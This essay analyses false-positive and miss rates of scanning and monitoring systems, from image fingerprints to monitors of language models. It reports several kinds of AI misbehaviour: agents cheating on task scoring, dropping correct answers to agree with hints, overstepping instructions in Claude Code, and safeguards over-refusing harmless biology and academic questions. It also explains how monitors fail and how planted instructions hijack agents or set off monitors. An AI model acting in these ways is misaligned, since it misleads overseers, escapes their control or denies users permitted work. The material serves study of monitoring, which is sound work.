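The missed matches are harder to interpret. The celebrity collection contains at least 4,629 pictures that the researchers thought should match another one, and NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of these among the unblurred photos. Some were identical copies, but others had a different filter or showed the same person in a very similar pose. A system that looks for copies of known pictures has little need to match two separate photographs, even if they were taken a second apart. The researchers also counted only identical fingerprints as matches. They read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too, whereas Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* states that Apple's system needed exact ones. Allowing near matches would find more copies but also produce more false matches.

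Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. This confirms that the collisions are real, but it doesn't show how often they would happen with customers' photos and the actual list. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices for a purpose that Apple hasn't disclosed. In a newer version that appeared on Macs around the end of 2023, the researchers again found 12 collisions among unblurred faces, but 50 with light blur and more than 1,000 with heavy blur.

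### From a set of portraits to a list

The "effective bits" in the table are the length of an ideal fingerprint that would produce the same number of collisions. With an ideal fingerprint of n bits, two different pictures have a 2^−n chance of colliding. Among the unblurred faces, 24 photos shared a fingerprint with a different picture, which is the number an ideal fingerprint of about 30.7 bits would produce. For these portraits, NeuralHash works about as well as an ideal fingerprint a third of its length, and roughly one pair in 1.7 billion collides.

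The researchers use this measure to estimate the false-positive rate at larger scales. They predict 0.06% for a million unblurred faces, 0.55% for ten million and 5.46% for 100 million. For 100 million heavily blurred faces, they predict 77.51%.

These percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of pictures in one set that collide with *any other picture in the same set*. Each picture in a larger set has more others to collide with, so the share rises. A scanner doesn't compare customers' photos with each other. It compares each one with a list, and for a list of L entries the chance of a false match is approximately

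L × 2^−30.7

This formula doesn't include the number of photos that customers upload. Uploading ten times as many photos produces ten times as many false matches, but the rate per photo stays the same. The 5.46% would apply only to a list of 100 million portraits.

Real lists are shorter. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) cites about 300,000 images for Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and 29 million fingerprints for the vendor Safer, although Safer's figure includes videos and cryptographic hashes. If every entry were a portrait like those in the celebrity collection, a list of 300,000 would falsely match 0.02% of portraits, and a list of a million would falsely match 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

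The largest predictions are probably too high even for sets of that size. The method treats all pictures of one type as equally likely to collide, but some heavily blurred portraits shared one fingerprint with four others. If a minority of featureless pictures causes most of the collisions, a larger set will add collisions among those pictures, while many of the others still won't collide. The researchers' formula fitted their own data well, but 100 million pictures is about 500 times as many as they had. This problem makes little difference at 0.06%.

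That rate is still almost 20,000 times what Apple measured. Most of the gap comes from the kind of pictures used, since two celebrity portraits are about 300 times more likely to collide than two ImageNet pictures, and Apple's 100 million photos were presumably a mixture, as ImageNet's are. The remaining factor of about 65 could come from a list much shorter than a million, or from abuse images resembling ordinary photos less than ImageNet's pictures resemble each other.

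Abuse images and family snapshots fall somewhere in between. Many contain faces, but few are close, frontal portraits like a celebrity's publicity shot. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse images to help them run tests on those images, but had received no positive response when they submitted the study. NCMEC or a large provider could fairly cheaply measure how often innocent photos produce a match by running a few million photos of people against the actual list and publishing the result and the list's length.

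Until then, the portrait rate is useful as a pessimistic case for Apple's threshold of thirty matches. If the list held a million portrait entries, a customer with 10,000 such portraits would have six false matches on average. The chance of reaching thirty would be about one in 700 billion, close to Apple's target of one in a trillion. A portrait photographer with 50,000 would have 29 false matches on average and nearly an even chance of crossing the threshold. Even on this assumption, the threshold would work well for most people, but it could fail for someone who takes a very large number of pictures of one kind.

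### PhotoDNA and "one in 50 billion"

Apple never launched its scanner. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid, has been in use since 2009. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) credited it with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018. PhotoDNA describes a picture with 144 numbers and treats two pictures as a match if the distance between their numbers is below a threshold that Microsoft hasn't published.

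Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a leaked copy of PhotoDNA on the unblurred celebrity photos at two thresholds that earlier research had recommended. At 150, the stricter threshold, they found one false match and missed 24% of the similar pictures. At 175, they found 32 false matches and missed 18%. For a list of a million portraits, that means a false match for one in about 20,000 photos at 150 and one in about 640 at 175. PhotoDNA did worse than NeuralHash at the looser threshold, even though its fingerprint is twelve times as long.

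The recommendation came from Steinebach, who had found no false matches below a distance of 200. The 2026 study's results are compatible with that finding, although the study presents them as contradicting it. Steinebach's larger test compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a collection of 160,000, which makes about 96 million pairs, while the celebrity photos form 20.5 billion. At the rate found among the celebrity photos, Steinebach should have expected about 0.15 false matches at a threshold of 175, so finding none was the most likely result. Steinebach warned that the tests were minimal compared with practical use and that services might need a lower threshold.

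The detection figures also measure different things. Steinebach compressed or resized pictures, and PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of these copies at the recommended thresholds. It did much worse with cropped copies, and a threshold loose enough to catch them would have produced many false matches. The 24% figure in the later study is based partly on separate photographs in similar poses, so it doesn't estimate how many recirculated abuse images PhotoDNA misses.

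Neither study's result is close to the figure that politicians usually hear. The European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress, which gives an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but no method or data. A report for the children's charity 5Rights repeated Farid's sentence almost word for word.

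The figure predates the testimony. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid listed requirements for a detection technology, one of which was to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. When Fairbrother (2021) read out these requirements in an interview for *Safeguarding Podcast* and suggested that they had been "set up to fail", Farid agreed and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet, then or now. Farid was referring to software that tries to recognise abuse in any picture, and explained that PhotoDNA solved the easier problem of finding known pictures. But a few minutes later Farid described PhotoDNA as distinct to about one in 50 billion. It seems likely that people gradually came to treat the target as a measurement. Someone at Microsoft may have run a test that supports the figure, but nobody has published one.

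The figure of one in 50 billion could refer to pairs of pictures or to individual photos. It is plausible for pairs, because the 2026 study found one false match in 20.5 billion pairs at the stricter threshold, and a single event is compatible with a true rate of one in 50 billion. At that rate, a photo checked against a list of a million entries would have a one in 50,000 chance of a false match. The 2008 requirement and the Commission's wording suggest that the figure refers to photos. In that case, with a list of the same length, only one pair in 50 quadrillion could collide, but the rate among the portraits was more than a million times higher. Steinebach also mentions a claimed rate of less than one in a trillion, attributed to NCMEC, and suspects that it mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

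Defenders of PhotoDNA point to its record. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, a reply to scientists who criticised the EU's scanning plans, recalls that people made the same argument against PhotoDNA years ago and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". This defence has some merit. Facebook receives about a billion uploads a day, according to Farid's testimony. At the portrait rate for the stricter threshold and with a million entries, these would produce about 49,000 false matches a day. Over a year, that would be almost as many as all the reports NCMEC received in 2020, and NCMEC would surely have noticed. The rate for everyday uploads must therefore be much lower, or the list shorter, or the threshold stricter. With 80,000 entries, a figure that came up in Farid's interview, there would be about 3,900 false matches a day, which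 reviewers could clear without the public hearing of them. PhotoDNA's record is therefore good evidence against the worst estimates, but little evidence either way about a rate of one in 50 billion.

### Making a collision on purpose

In August 2021 a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software, and another, Cory Cornelius, used it to make two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Educated Guesswork called this unsurprising. A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar fingerprints, so an attacker who can run it can tell whether a small change has brought a picture closer to a chosen target, which isn't possible with a cryptographic hash.

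In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used 20,580 pictures of dogs as a harmless stand-in for the list of abuse images and tried to alter 10,000 other photos so that each one's fingerprint matched that of a dog picture. They succeeded with about 91%. The changes left patches of colour on most of the altered photos, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to see. The researchers had the whole list and could choose the dog picture whose fingerprint was already closest to each photo's, whereas an attacker who knew only a few fingerprints would have less choice.

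The results for PhotoDNA are worse. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out how PhotoDNA calculates its fingerprints, a method Microsoft had never published. They then produced deliberate collisions on a laptop in seconds or minutes, with a success rate close to 100%. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

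The rates for chance collisions don't measure the risk of deliberate ones. Educated Guesswork makes the same point about the threshold of thirty matches, which protects reasonably well against accidents but not at all against an attacker, because someone who can make one matching picture can make thirty.

### Framing an innocent person

Producing a match is easy, but incriminating someone by sending them altered pictures is not as easy as Deryck and colleagues conclude. To frame an iCloud customer under Apple's plan, an attacker would have needed the fingerprints of pictures on the list and about thirty altered pictures that matched them. The victim would have had to keep the altered pictures and upload them to iCloud. The pictures would then have had to match a second fingerprint that the attacker had never seen, and Apple's reviewers would have had to decide that they showed child abuse.

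Apple encrypted the list, but this is a modest obstacle, because anyone who has a listed picture and a copy of NeuralHash can compute the picture's fingerprint. Collecting abuse images is a serious crime, but Struppek and colleagues note that an attacker could do it and would probably obtain some of the listed ones.

The second fingerprint is a better defence if it stays secret and tends to make different mistakes from the first. Educated Guesswork guessed that Apple's would be structured like NeuralHash, and suggested that Apple publish figures on how often the two were wrong about the same pictures, which wouldn't have required revealing the method. Roboflow was uneasy about any system whose safety depends on keeping the list and the second model secret. Struppek and colleagues add that a second check on the server only works if the provider can see the pictures, which weakens the privacy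 argument for scanning on the phone. That objection doesn't apply to a company that already receives its users' uploads in readable form, as a chatbot provider does.

When a human reviews each match, an attack can succeed only with an altered picture ambiguous enough for the victim to keep and for a hurried reviewer to misjudge. The victim may well keep a picture that looks harmless, but the reviewer will clear it. A picture that looks like abuse may convince the reviewer, but most people would delete it at once, and an attacker who has such pictures could send a real abuse image without needing a collision. Apple's reviewers would have seen low-resolution copies, which makes a misjudgment somewhat more likely.

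Farid also regards human review as the main safeguard, and in the interview with Fairbrother called a threshold of thirty matches "preposterously high". Farid would have sent every match, or perhaps every second one on the same account, to a reviewer. Because strangers would then see some innocent people's private photos, Farid accepted this only if errors occurred about once in a billion times, and said that nobody should use a technology that was wrong once in a thousand. NeuralHash's pessimistic error rate for portraits, one in 1,700, is uncomfortably close to one in a thousand. At such error rates, a high threshold protects people's privacy, but it also lets someone with 29 known abuse images go unnoticed.

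Not every company has a reviewer. Farid recalled that when PhotoDNA came out, some companies decided to trust it and send matches to NCMEC without looking at them. He was comfortable with this because someone at NCMEC would look before the police contacted anyone. But if the match is false, the company has by then reported an innocent user and may have closed the account. Framing by collision is therefore a serious threat only where a match is enough to trigger action against the user before a person looks at the picture.

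### Flooding the reviewers and planting entries

An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can flood the system with false alarms without fooling a reviewer. Struppek and colleagues describe doing this by spreading altered pictures to many devices. The pictures can look harmless, which helps the attack because more people will save and share them. This would have been difficult against Apple's design, because each account needed about thirty matches and the second fingerprint would have rejected most of the pictures before anyone saw them. A service that reviews every PhotoDNA match has neither protection. Once some listed fingerprints are known, flooding is probably the most practical of these attacks. It would harm children whose real cases would wait in the same queue, and innocent users whose pictures would get only a few seconds of a tired reviewer's attention. A company can defend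 itself by running a second fingerprint before review and by grouping identical pictures so that a reviewer clears each one only once.

Planting entries in the list takes no technical skill, only influence over whoever keeps it. A government could have the fingerprint of a protest poster added and learn who has the poster. The fingerprinting would work as designed, and the second fingerprint would not help because it would come from the same poster. Struppek and colleagues describe a subtler version in which the government leaves the list alone and circulates political pictures altered to match genuine entries. A second fingerprint would expose these false matches.

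To guard against a corrupted list, Apple planned to use only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, and to let auditors confirm that it had added nothing else. Educated Guesswork objected that two friendly governments could agree to submit each other's entries, and that the audit would show only that both organisations had supplied a fingerprint, not what the picture was. Apple also said that its reviewers would see a poster, not abuse, and report nobody. This works as long as the reviewers are independent of whoever corrupted the list. If one authority controls both the list and the review, or can give orders to the reviewers, improving the fingerprints will not protect the people who saved the poster.

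## Tests of monitors for language models

Most text can't be checked against a list, so AI companies use classifiers and language models to monitor it. Researchers test these monitors on benchmarks, which are collections of cases with known answers, and developers measure them on live traffic. In benchmarks from 2026, some monitors wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless cases, while a system that Anthropic tried out on real traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. The two kinds of test use very different cases and often count different things.

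### Three benchmarks from 2026

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 language models could tell acceptable AI responses from misbehaviour. It used 3,010 responses, pairing each bad one with an acceptable one for the same task. The monitors checked 1,172 responses for breaches of safety rules or permissions, 962 for giving up a correct answer to agree with a hint, and 876 for cheating on a task's scoring. The table gives overall results for four of the monitors, which were asked for either a yes-or-no answer alone or an answer with quoted evidence.

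| Monitor | Missed, yes/no | False alarms, yes/no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

When told to quote their evidence, all four models missed less, but three also raised more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suspect that the instruction leads monitors to read too much into passages that are easy to quote.

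At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, these error rates would make a monitor useless on general traffic. Out of a million responses, 100 would be bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering yes or no, would flag 85 of them along with about 360,000 acceptable ones, so only about one flag in 4,200 would be correct.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the acceptable responses in the benchmark answer the same awkward requests as the bad ones, and most real traffic is easier to judge. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been correct. For safety questions, Yang and colleagues took pairs of answers from an older dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred, and counted the preferred answer as acceptable, even though it could still be harmful. The labels are more reliable for the cheating cases, where two reviewers had to agree, and for the hint cases, where the AI system had answered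 correctly until it saw the hint.

Training helps a monitor detect the kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code. In the test, it missed almost none of the insecure code and raised false alarms on 3% of the acceptable code. But it missed 86% of the cases in which an AI system cheated on a programming task, a kind of misbehaviour that was not in its training data.

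*PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can give early warning. Its 1,000 sequences of actions by AI agents stop before any openly unethical step, and the monitor has to predict whether one would have followed. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, some of them with a hidden unethical aim. Under the researchers' standards, a monitor should miss no more than 25% of the unethical sequences, and at least 70% of its flags should be correct if 8% of all sequences are unethical.

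None of the seven monitors in the main comparison met both criteria. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. The open model gpt-oss-120B had a precision of 90% but missed 62%. A version of Qwen3-30B came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%.

GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the harmful sequences and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. But the benchmark contains at most 1,000 harmless sequences, so by the rule of three the false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. If 1 in 10,000 sequences were harmful, precision would then be about 2%.

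In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi released about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, an outsider has planted an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Within that limit, one of the better monitors caught 94% of the split tasks, but it often flagged them too early, at a harmless preparatory step.

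The benchmark also has 1,644 control transcripts that begin like harmful ones but in which the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the controls on most models. A monitor that read the whole conversation for harmful intent flagged between 82% and 99% of them. In use, such monitors would often interrupt or report users whose requests the model was about to decline.

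Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. If it is meant to prevent harm, they are unnecessary, because the agent has already prevented it. If the rules forbid the request itself, as OpenAI's do for abuse material, a flag may be right, since the users in these transcripts wanted something harmful. More worryingly, the intent monitor gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10 on almost every model. On a live service, models sometimes refuse harmless requests they have misunderstood. A monitor that treats refusals as suspicious would then count the model's mistake against the user.

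### What Anthropic measured on real traffic

Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) used to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, stopped 95% of test jailbreaks and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant. With so few events, the true effect could be zero or about twice as large. When applied to all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive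 rate of about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system screens every exchange with a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and takes very little compute. In a trial on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries.

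The researchers compare their false-alarm rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the newer figure counts queries and the earlier one counts conversations. If each conversation had eight queries and each query were flagged independently, a rate of 0.05% per query would flag about 0.4% of conversations. Their rebuilt version of the older design flagged 0.073% of queries, which suggests that false alarms fell by less than the comparison with 0.38% implies.

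The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries. The figure also limits precision, the share of flags that are correct. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct. If the real share were one in a million, one flag in 500 would be correct.

Anthropic uses another two-stage system in Claude Code, its programming agent, to decide whether the agent may take a risky action without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions. The first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't explain who decided that the blocked actions were harmless.

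The second stage repeated about one in 21 of the first stage's false flags, even though both use the same model and almost the same instructions. The main difference is that the second stage reasons before deciding. But it also let more dangerous actions through. The test used 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions and an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it later. On these, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

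At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions in a session has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. Anthropic accepts this risk because the agent usually has to retry only once after a block.

### Biology and hacking safeguards

When it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic admitted that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the model's deliberately cautious new safeguards. These cover areas including biology and hacking, and pass blocked requests to a less capable model. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the company said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Despite the headline, that figure includes correct triggers as well as false alarms.

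In June 2026 an independent tester using the name seconds0 gave 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. Its safeguards blocked 43 (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The differences between subjects are more informative than the overall 36%, which depends on how many questions came from each subject and so can't be taken as the rate for users in general.

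In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after asking experts what it should allow. By September, according to Anthropic's support pages, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. If so, the retraining probably fixed much of what seconds0 had found.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin for hacking because the model is more capable. The model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security researcher can't tell from these comparisons how often to expect a block.

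### How rare are forbidden requests?

The 8% base rate in *PreAct-Bench* has weak support. The researchers took it from two collections of chatbot conversations published in 2023 and 2024. They acknowledge that the share of malicious requests by users isn't the same as the share of misconduct by agents, but used it as the closest substitute they had.

Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for all flagged queries suggests a base rate at least 160 times lower than 8%, unless the classifiers miss most offences. The two rates can both be right because they cover different behaviour, and rude or malicious messages of any sort are far more common than serious attempts to build a weapon. The example monitor in *PreAct-Bench* is right in 44% of its flags at a base rate of 8%, but would be right in only 0.4% of them at 0.05%. Developers therefore need a separate estimate of the base rate for each offence.

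Such an estimate also depends on whether it counts messages or users. If one message in a hundred from a user is forbidden, only 1% of that user's messages are in breach, but the user still counts as in breach. The share of users in breach will therefore usually be higher than the share of messages, and a company that suspends accounts needs to know the share of users.

The number of flags alone doesn't show how accurate a monitor is, because almost all the flags on 0.05% of queries could be wrong, or almost all could be right. To measure accuracy, someone has to label the flagged queries and a sample of the rest, and labellers often disagree.

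### Why text is harder than pictures

Two people comparing a photograph with a known abuse image will usually agree on whether they match. In *PreAct-Bench*, by contrast, people judging whether a sequence of actions was heading towards something unethical had an average agreement of 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers had already removed annotators who performed far worse than the rest, so agreement among ordinary reviewers may be lower.

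Using language models to label cases doesn't remove the disagreement. For the split tasks in their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 mark the message at which an agent first committed to something harmful. When another model labelled 40 of the transcripts, the two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. A difference of one or two messages hardly affects whether a transcript is judged harmful, but it can change whether a user is judged to have already done something wrong when the monitor stopped the conversation.

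People with opposite aims can also send the same request. Someone who asks an AI to find the flaw in a piece of server software may want to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic's biology classifier deliberately blocks such dual-use content, even after the retraining. From the company's point of view these blocks are correct, so they won't appear in any count of false positives. But a vaccine researcher with a legitimate question is still refused because of what other people might do with the answer.

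Only some kinds of context help to separate the two. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of the prompt and the reply with one classifier that read both together, flags on real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038% of queries. Hired attackers also found serious weaknesses about half as often, but they found only two in the new system, so this difference could be due to chance. In Claude Code, by contrast, the classifier did worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own explanations and the results of its actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected an action such as a deletion but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to.

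### Who gets the false flags

An error rate averaged over all traffic hides differences between groups of users. Suppose a safeguard wrongly flags 0.05% of all queries, and all of those come from biologists, who send 1% of the traffic. The safeguard then wrongly flags 5% of biologists' queries, a hundred times the published average.

There is fairly strong evidence that scientists get more than their share of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers they compared it with did. The test by seconds0 also supports this conclusion.

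Safeguards can be stricter on harmless requests than on riskier ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts sorted by risk and found that GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. Across all models and risk levels, a panel of three judges classified 30% of answers as refusals, or 47% if partial answers are included.

The choice of model can matter as much as the question. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how well models screen biological sequences for hazards, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38% of harmless sequences and 83% of toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and 76%. Sonnet therefore blocked many more harmless sequences but caught, at most, slightly more toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost no sequences of either kind.

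There is less evidence about languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a classifier that decides when to push a model towards refusing, in languages for which models have little training text. When Google's Gemma still answered a harmful request, the classifier had usually labelled the request harmless. When Qwen did so, the classifier had usually labelled it correctly as harmful. The method also made models refuse some harmless requests that they had previously answered, mostly ones close to the classifier's dividing line.

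A better-chosen threshold would therefore help with some models and do little for others. These results concern mistakes within such languages, so they don't establish that people who speak them get more false flags than English speakers. *PreAct-Bench* doesn't test this comparison, because all its cases are in English. To find out, a company could measure and publish its false-positive rate for each major language, using harmless conversations that fluent speakers have checked.

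### Harmless text that trips a safeguard

Someone can write or place harmless text to trigger a monitor, much like creating a deliberate image collision. The aim may be to get another person blocked or to disrupt a service. The attacker doesn't need a secret list, because text that merely looks alarming may be enough.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains an indirect test. Every transcript about planted instructions contains one, but in 947 of them the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task, so a monitor should not flag these transcripts. When Gemma 4 read the whole conversation for harmful intent, its false-positive rate on them was at least 63% at every threshold that still caught anything. Five other models had minimum rates between 11% and 30%. Three more stayed within the 10% limit, but only at thresholds that missed about three-quarters or more of the real hijackings.

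In those flagged transcripts, neither the user nor the agent had done anything wrong. The planted text was meant to hijack the agent, and nobody had tuned it to set off a monitor, so text tuned for that purpose might set one off more often. But the transcripts are artificial, and the test doesn't measure how often anyone tries this against real users.

The most effective defence in the benchmark was to instruct the monitor to judge what the agent did and disregard how alarming the surrounding text was. With those instructions, Gemma 4 caught 99.7% of the hijacked sessions while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones. Anthropic goes further in Claude Code by giving the classifier that approves the agent's actions none of the material the agent reads, so planted text can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans the incoming material and, if it finds something suspicious,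 adds a warning for the agent and lets the work continue.

This defence suits agents better than ordinary chatbots. If a user asks a chatbot to summarise a document that contains an alarming passage, the only action to judge is the reply, and a good summary may repeat the passage. Averaging scores can help when the alarming part is very short. To prevent accidental false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a single odd token would be less likely to trigger it. A longer passage would still raise the average.

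Companies can also limit the damage from false flags. When the Claude Code classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the program ends, so someone who could provoke repeated blocks might interrupt automated work. On Fable 5, users can edit a blocked message and try again, or send it to a less capable model.

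Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those stopped by the biology classifier, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only in the categories with the fewest false positives, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked there by mistake is still charged.

Before a company acts against an account, it should check who wrote the text that caused the flag. A planted passage is easier to detect than an altered photograph, because a reviewer can read it and see that it came from a web page or a stranger's email, provided the company has kept a record of its source. Without that record, the passage may look like something the user typed. Businesses that let the public write to their chatbots are especially vulnerable, since any visitor can send alarming text through the business's account. OpenAI tells a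 developer about an offending user before banning the developer, which gives such a business a chance to remove the visitor and keep its service running.

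## What scanning of private messages and photos has produced

Companies have scanned private photos and messages for abuse images since PhotoDNA came into use in 2009, so the record of results is much longer than for any AI service. The most detailed figures come from Europe. EU privacy law forbids companies to search private messages without users' consent, but a temporary exception from 2021 to April 2026 let them scan voluntarily for child abuse. The exception required them to report every year on what they found and how often they were wrong. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) compiles the reports for 2023 and 2024 from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for teenagers and young adults.

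### How rare the material is

Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, or about 2.7 per million. The rate in 2023 was the same. LinkedIn scanned more than 22 million images from the EU in 2024 and found one that showed abuse. In 2023, it found two among more than 24 million. Google, Meta and Yubo didn't disclose how much they scanned.

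The true base rates are probably higher, because these figures count only what the software found, and fingerprints miss new pictures and some altered copies of old ones. The rates also count items, not people, and one person may send many items. Google's 1,824 confirmed items in 2024 came from 503 accounts. LinkedIn's rate is based on so few images that it could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, both rates are well below the one in 100,000 assumed for the invented chatbot monitor.

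With a base rate this low, nine in ten of Microsoft's matches would be right only if it made no more than about 2,900 false ones a year, a false-positive rate of one in 3.3 million. By the same standard, LinkedIn could make no more than one false match every nine years.

Fingerprint matching may be able to meet such a standard, but it would be hard for a classifier that looks for new images to do so. The Commission repeats a claim that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Neither number can be worked out from the other without the base rate, the share of pictures that show abuse. Both can be true only if that share is at least 9%, which is possible in a test set or a queue of suspicious uploads. At Microsoft's base rate, only about one in 370 flags from a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would be correct, even if it missed nothing. New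 abuse images may be more common than known ones, but they would have to be about 30,000 times more common to reach 9%, and they surely are not.

### What the error ratios measure

The Commission's report also has a table of "error ratios". The companies calculated them in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Fingerprint matches that reviewers rejected, by all fingerprint matches |
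| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action, by all flagged cases |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after a complaint, by all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed, by appeals |
| Microsoft | – | – | No ratio, for lack of data |

Google's and Yubo's ratios are the share of flags that people rejected, or 100% minus the precision. In 2024 Google's reviewers confirmed 1,824 of 1,834 matches. Yubo's share is much higher because its figures cover new images and grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust for sexual purposes. Its moderators often have to judge a conversation, and a case they took no action on may have been unpleasant without breaking a rule.

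Meta counted an action as a mistake only if the user complained and the company then agreed. Users contested about one action in twenty, so Meta's ratio leaves out any mistakes among the rest. The Commission states that the ratios reflect the technology alone, without human review, but Meta's can't, because it depends on the company's decisions on complaints.

LinkedIn's 0% in the table comes from dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, which is undefined, so it is not evidence of a perfect system. Microsoft reported reversing its decisions on 34 items. These would be about 0.6% of the total if they were among the roughly 5,800 items it identified in the EU in 2024, but 0.06% if they were among the 58,000 it identified worldwide over the two years.

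None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent items scanned that a company flags. Google disclosed how many matches its reviewers rejected but not how much it scanned, and Microsoft disclosed the reverse. Google's ten rejected matches in 2024 would mean a false-positive rate of one in a million if it scanned ten million items that year, but one in a billion if it scanned ten billion.

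The Commission nevertheless repeats the figure of one in 50 billion, again relying on Farid's testimony. At that rate, Google would have had to scan 500 billion items to get ten false matches, about fifty times the number Microsoft scanned worldwide. So nobody should use one in 50 billion to predict how many innocent pictures a working system will flag. The figure could still be correct for PhotoDNA, since Google may have used other fingerprints, and reviewers can reject a technically correct match if the picture on the list turns out not to show abuse.

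### Meta's 0.12% and the collision estimates

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who found the collisions among celebrity portraits, suggest that Meta's ratio supports their estimates. They predicted that 0.06% of portraits would collide in a set of a million, which looks similar to the 0.12% Meta reported for 2024.

The two figures, however, are shares of different things. The researchers estimated the share of innocent pictures that would collide with another picture. Meta divided its reversals by the 1.5 million items it had already acted on, nearly all of which it still considers abuse material. Its calculation leaves out the innocent pictures that passed through the scanner without a match, which make up almost all of the traffic.

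If Meta scanned ten billion items from EU users in 2024, its 1,800 reversals would come to one in 5.6 million items, a rate nearly 7,000 times lower than 0.12%. The real number of mistakes was probably higher, since some users don't complain, but there is no reason to expect the unknown mistakes to raise the rate to 0.12%.

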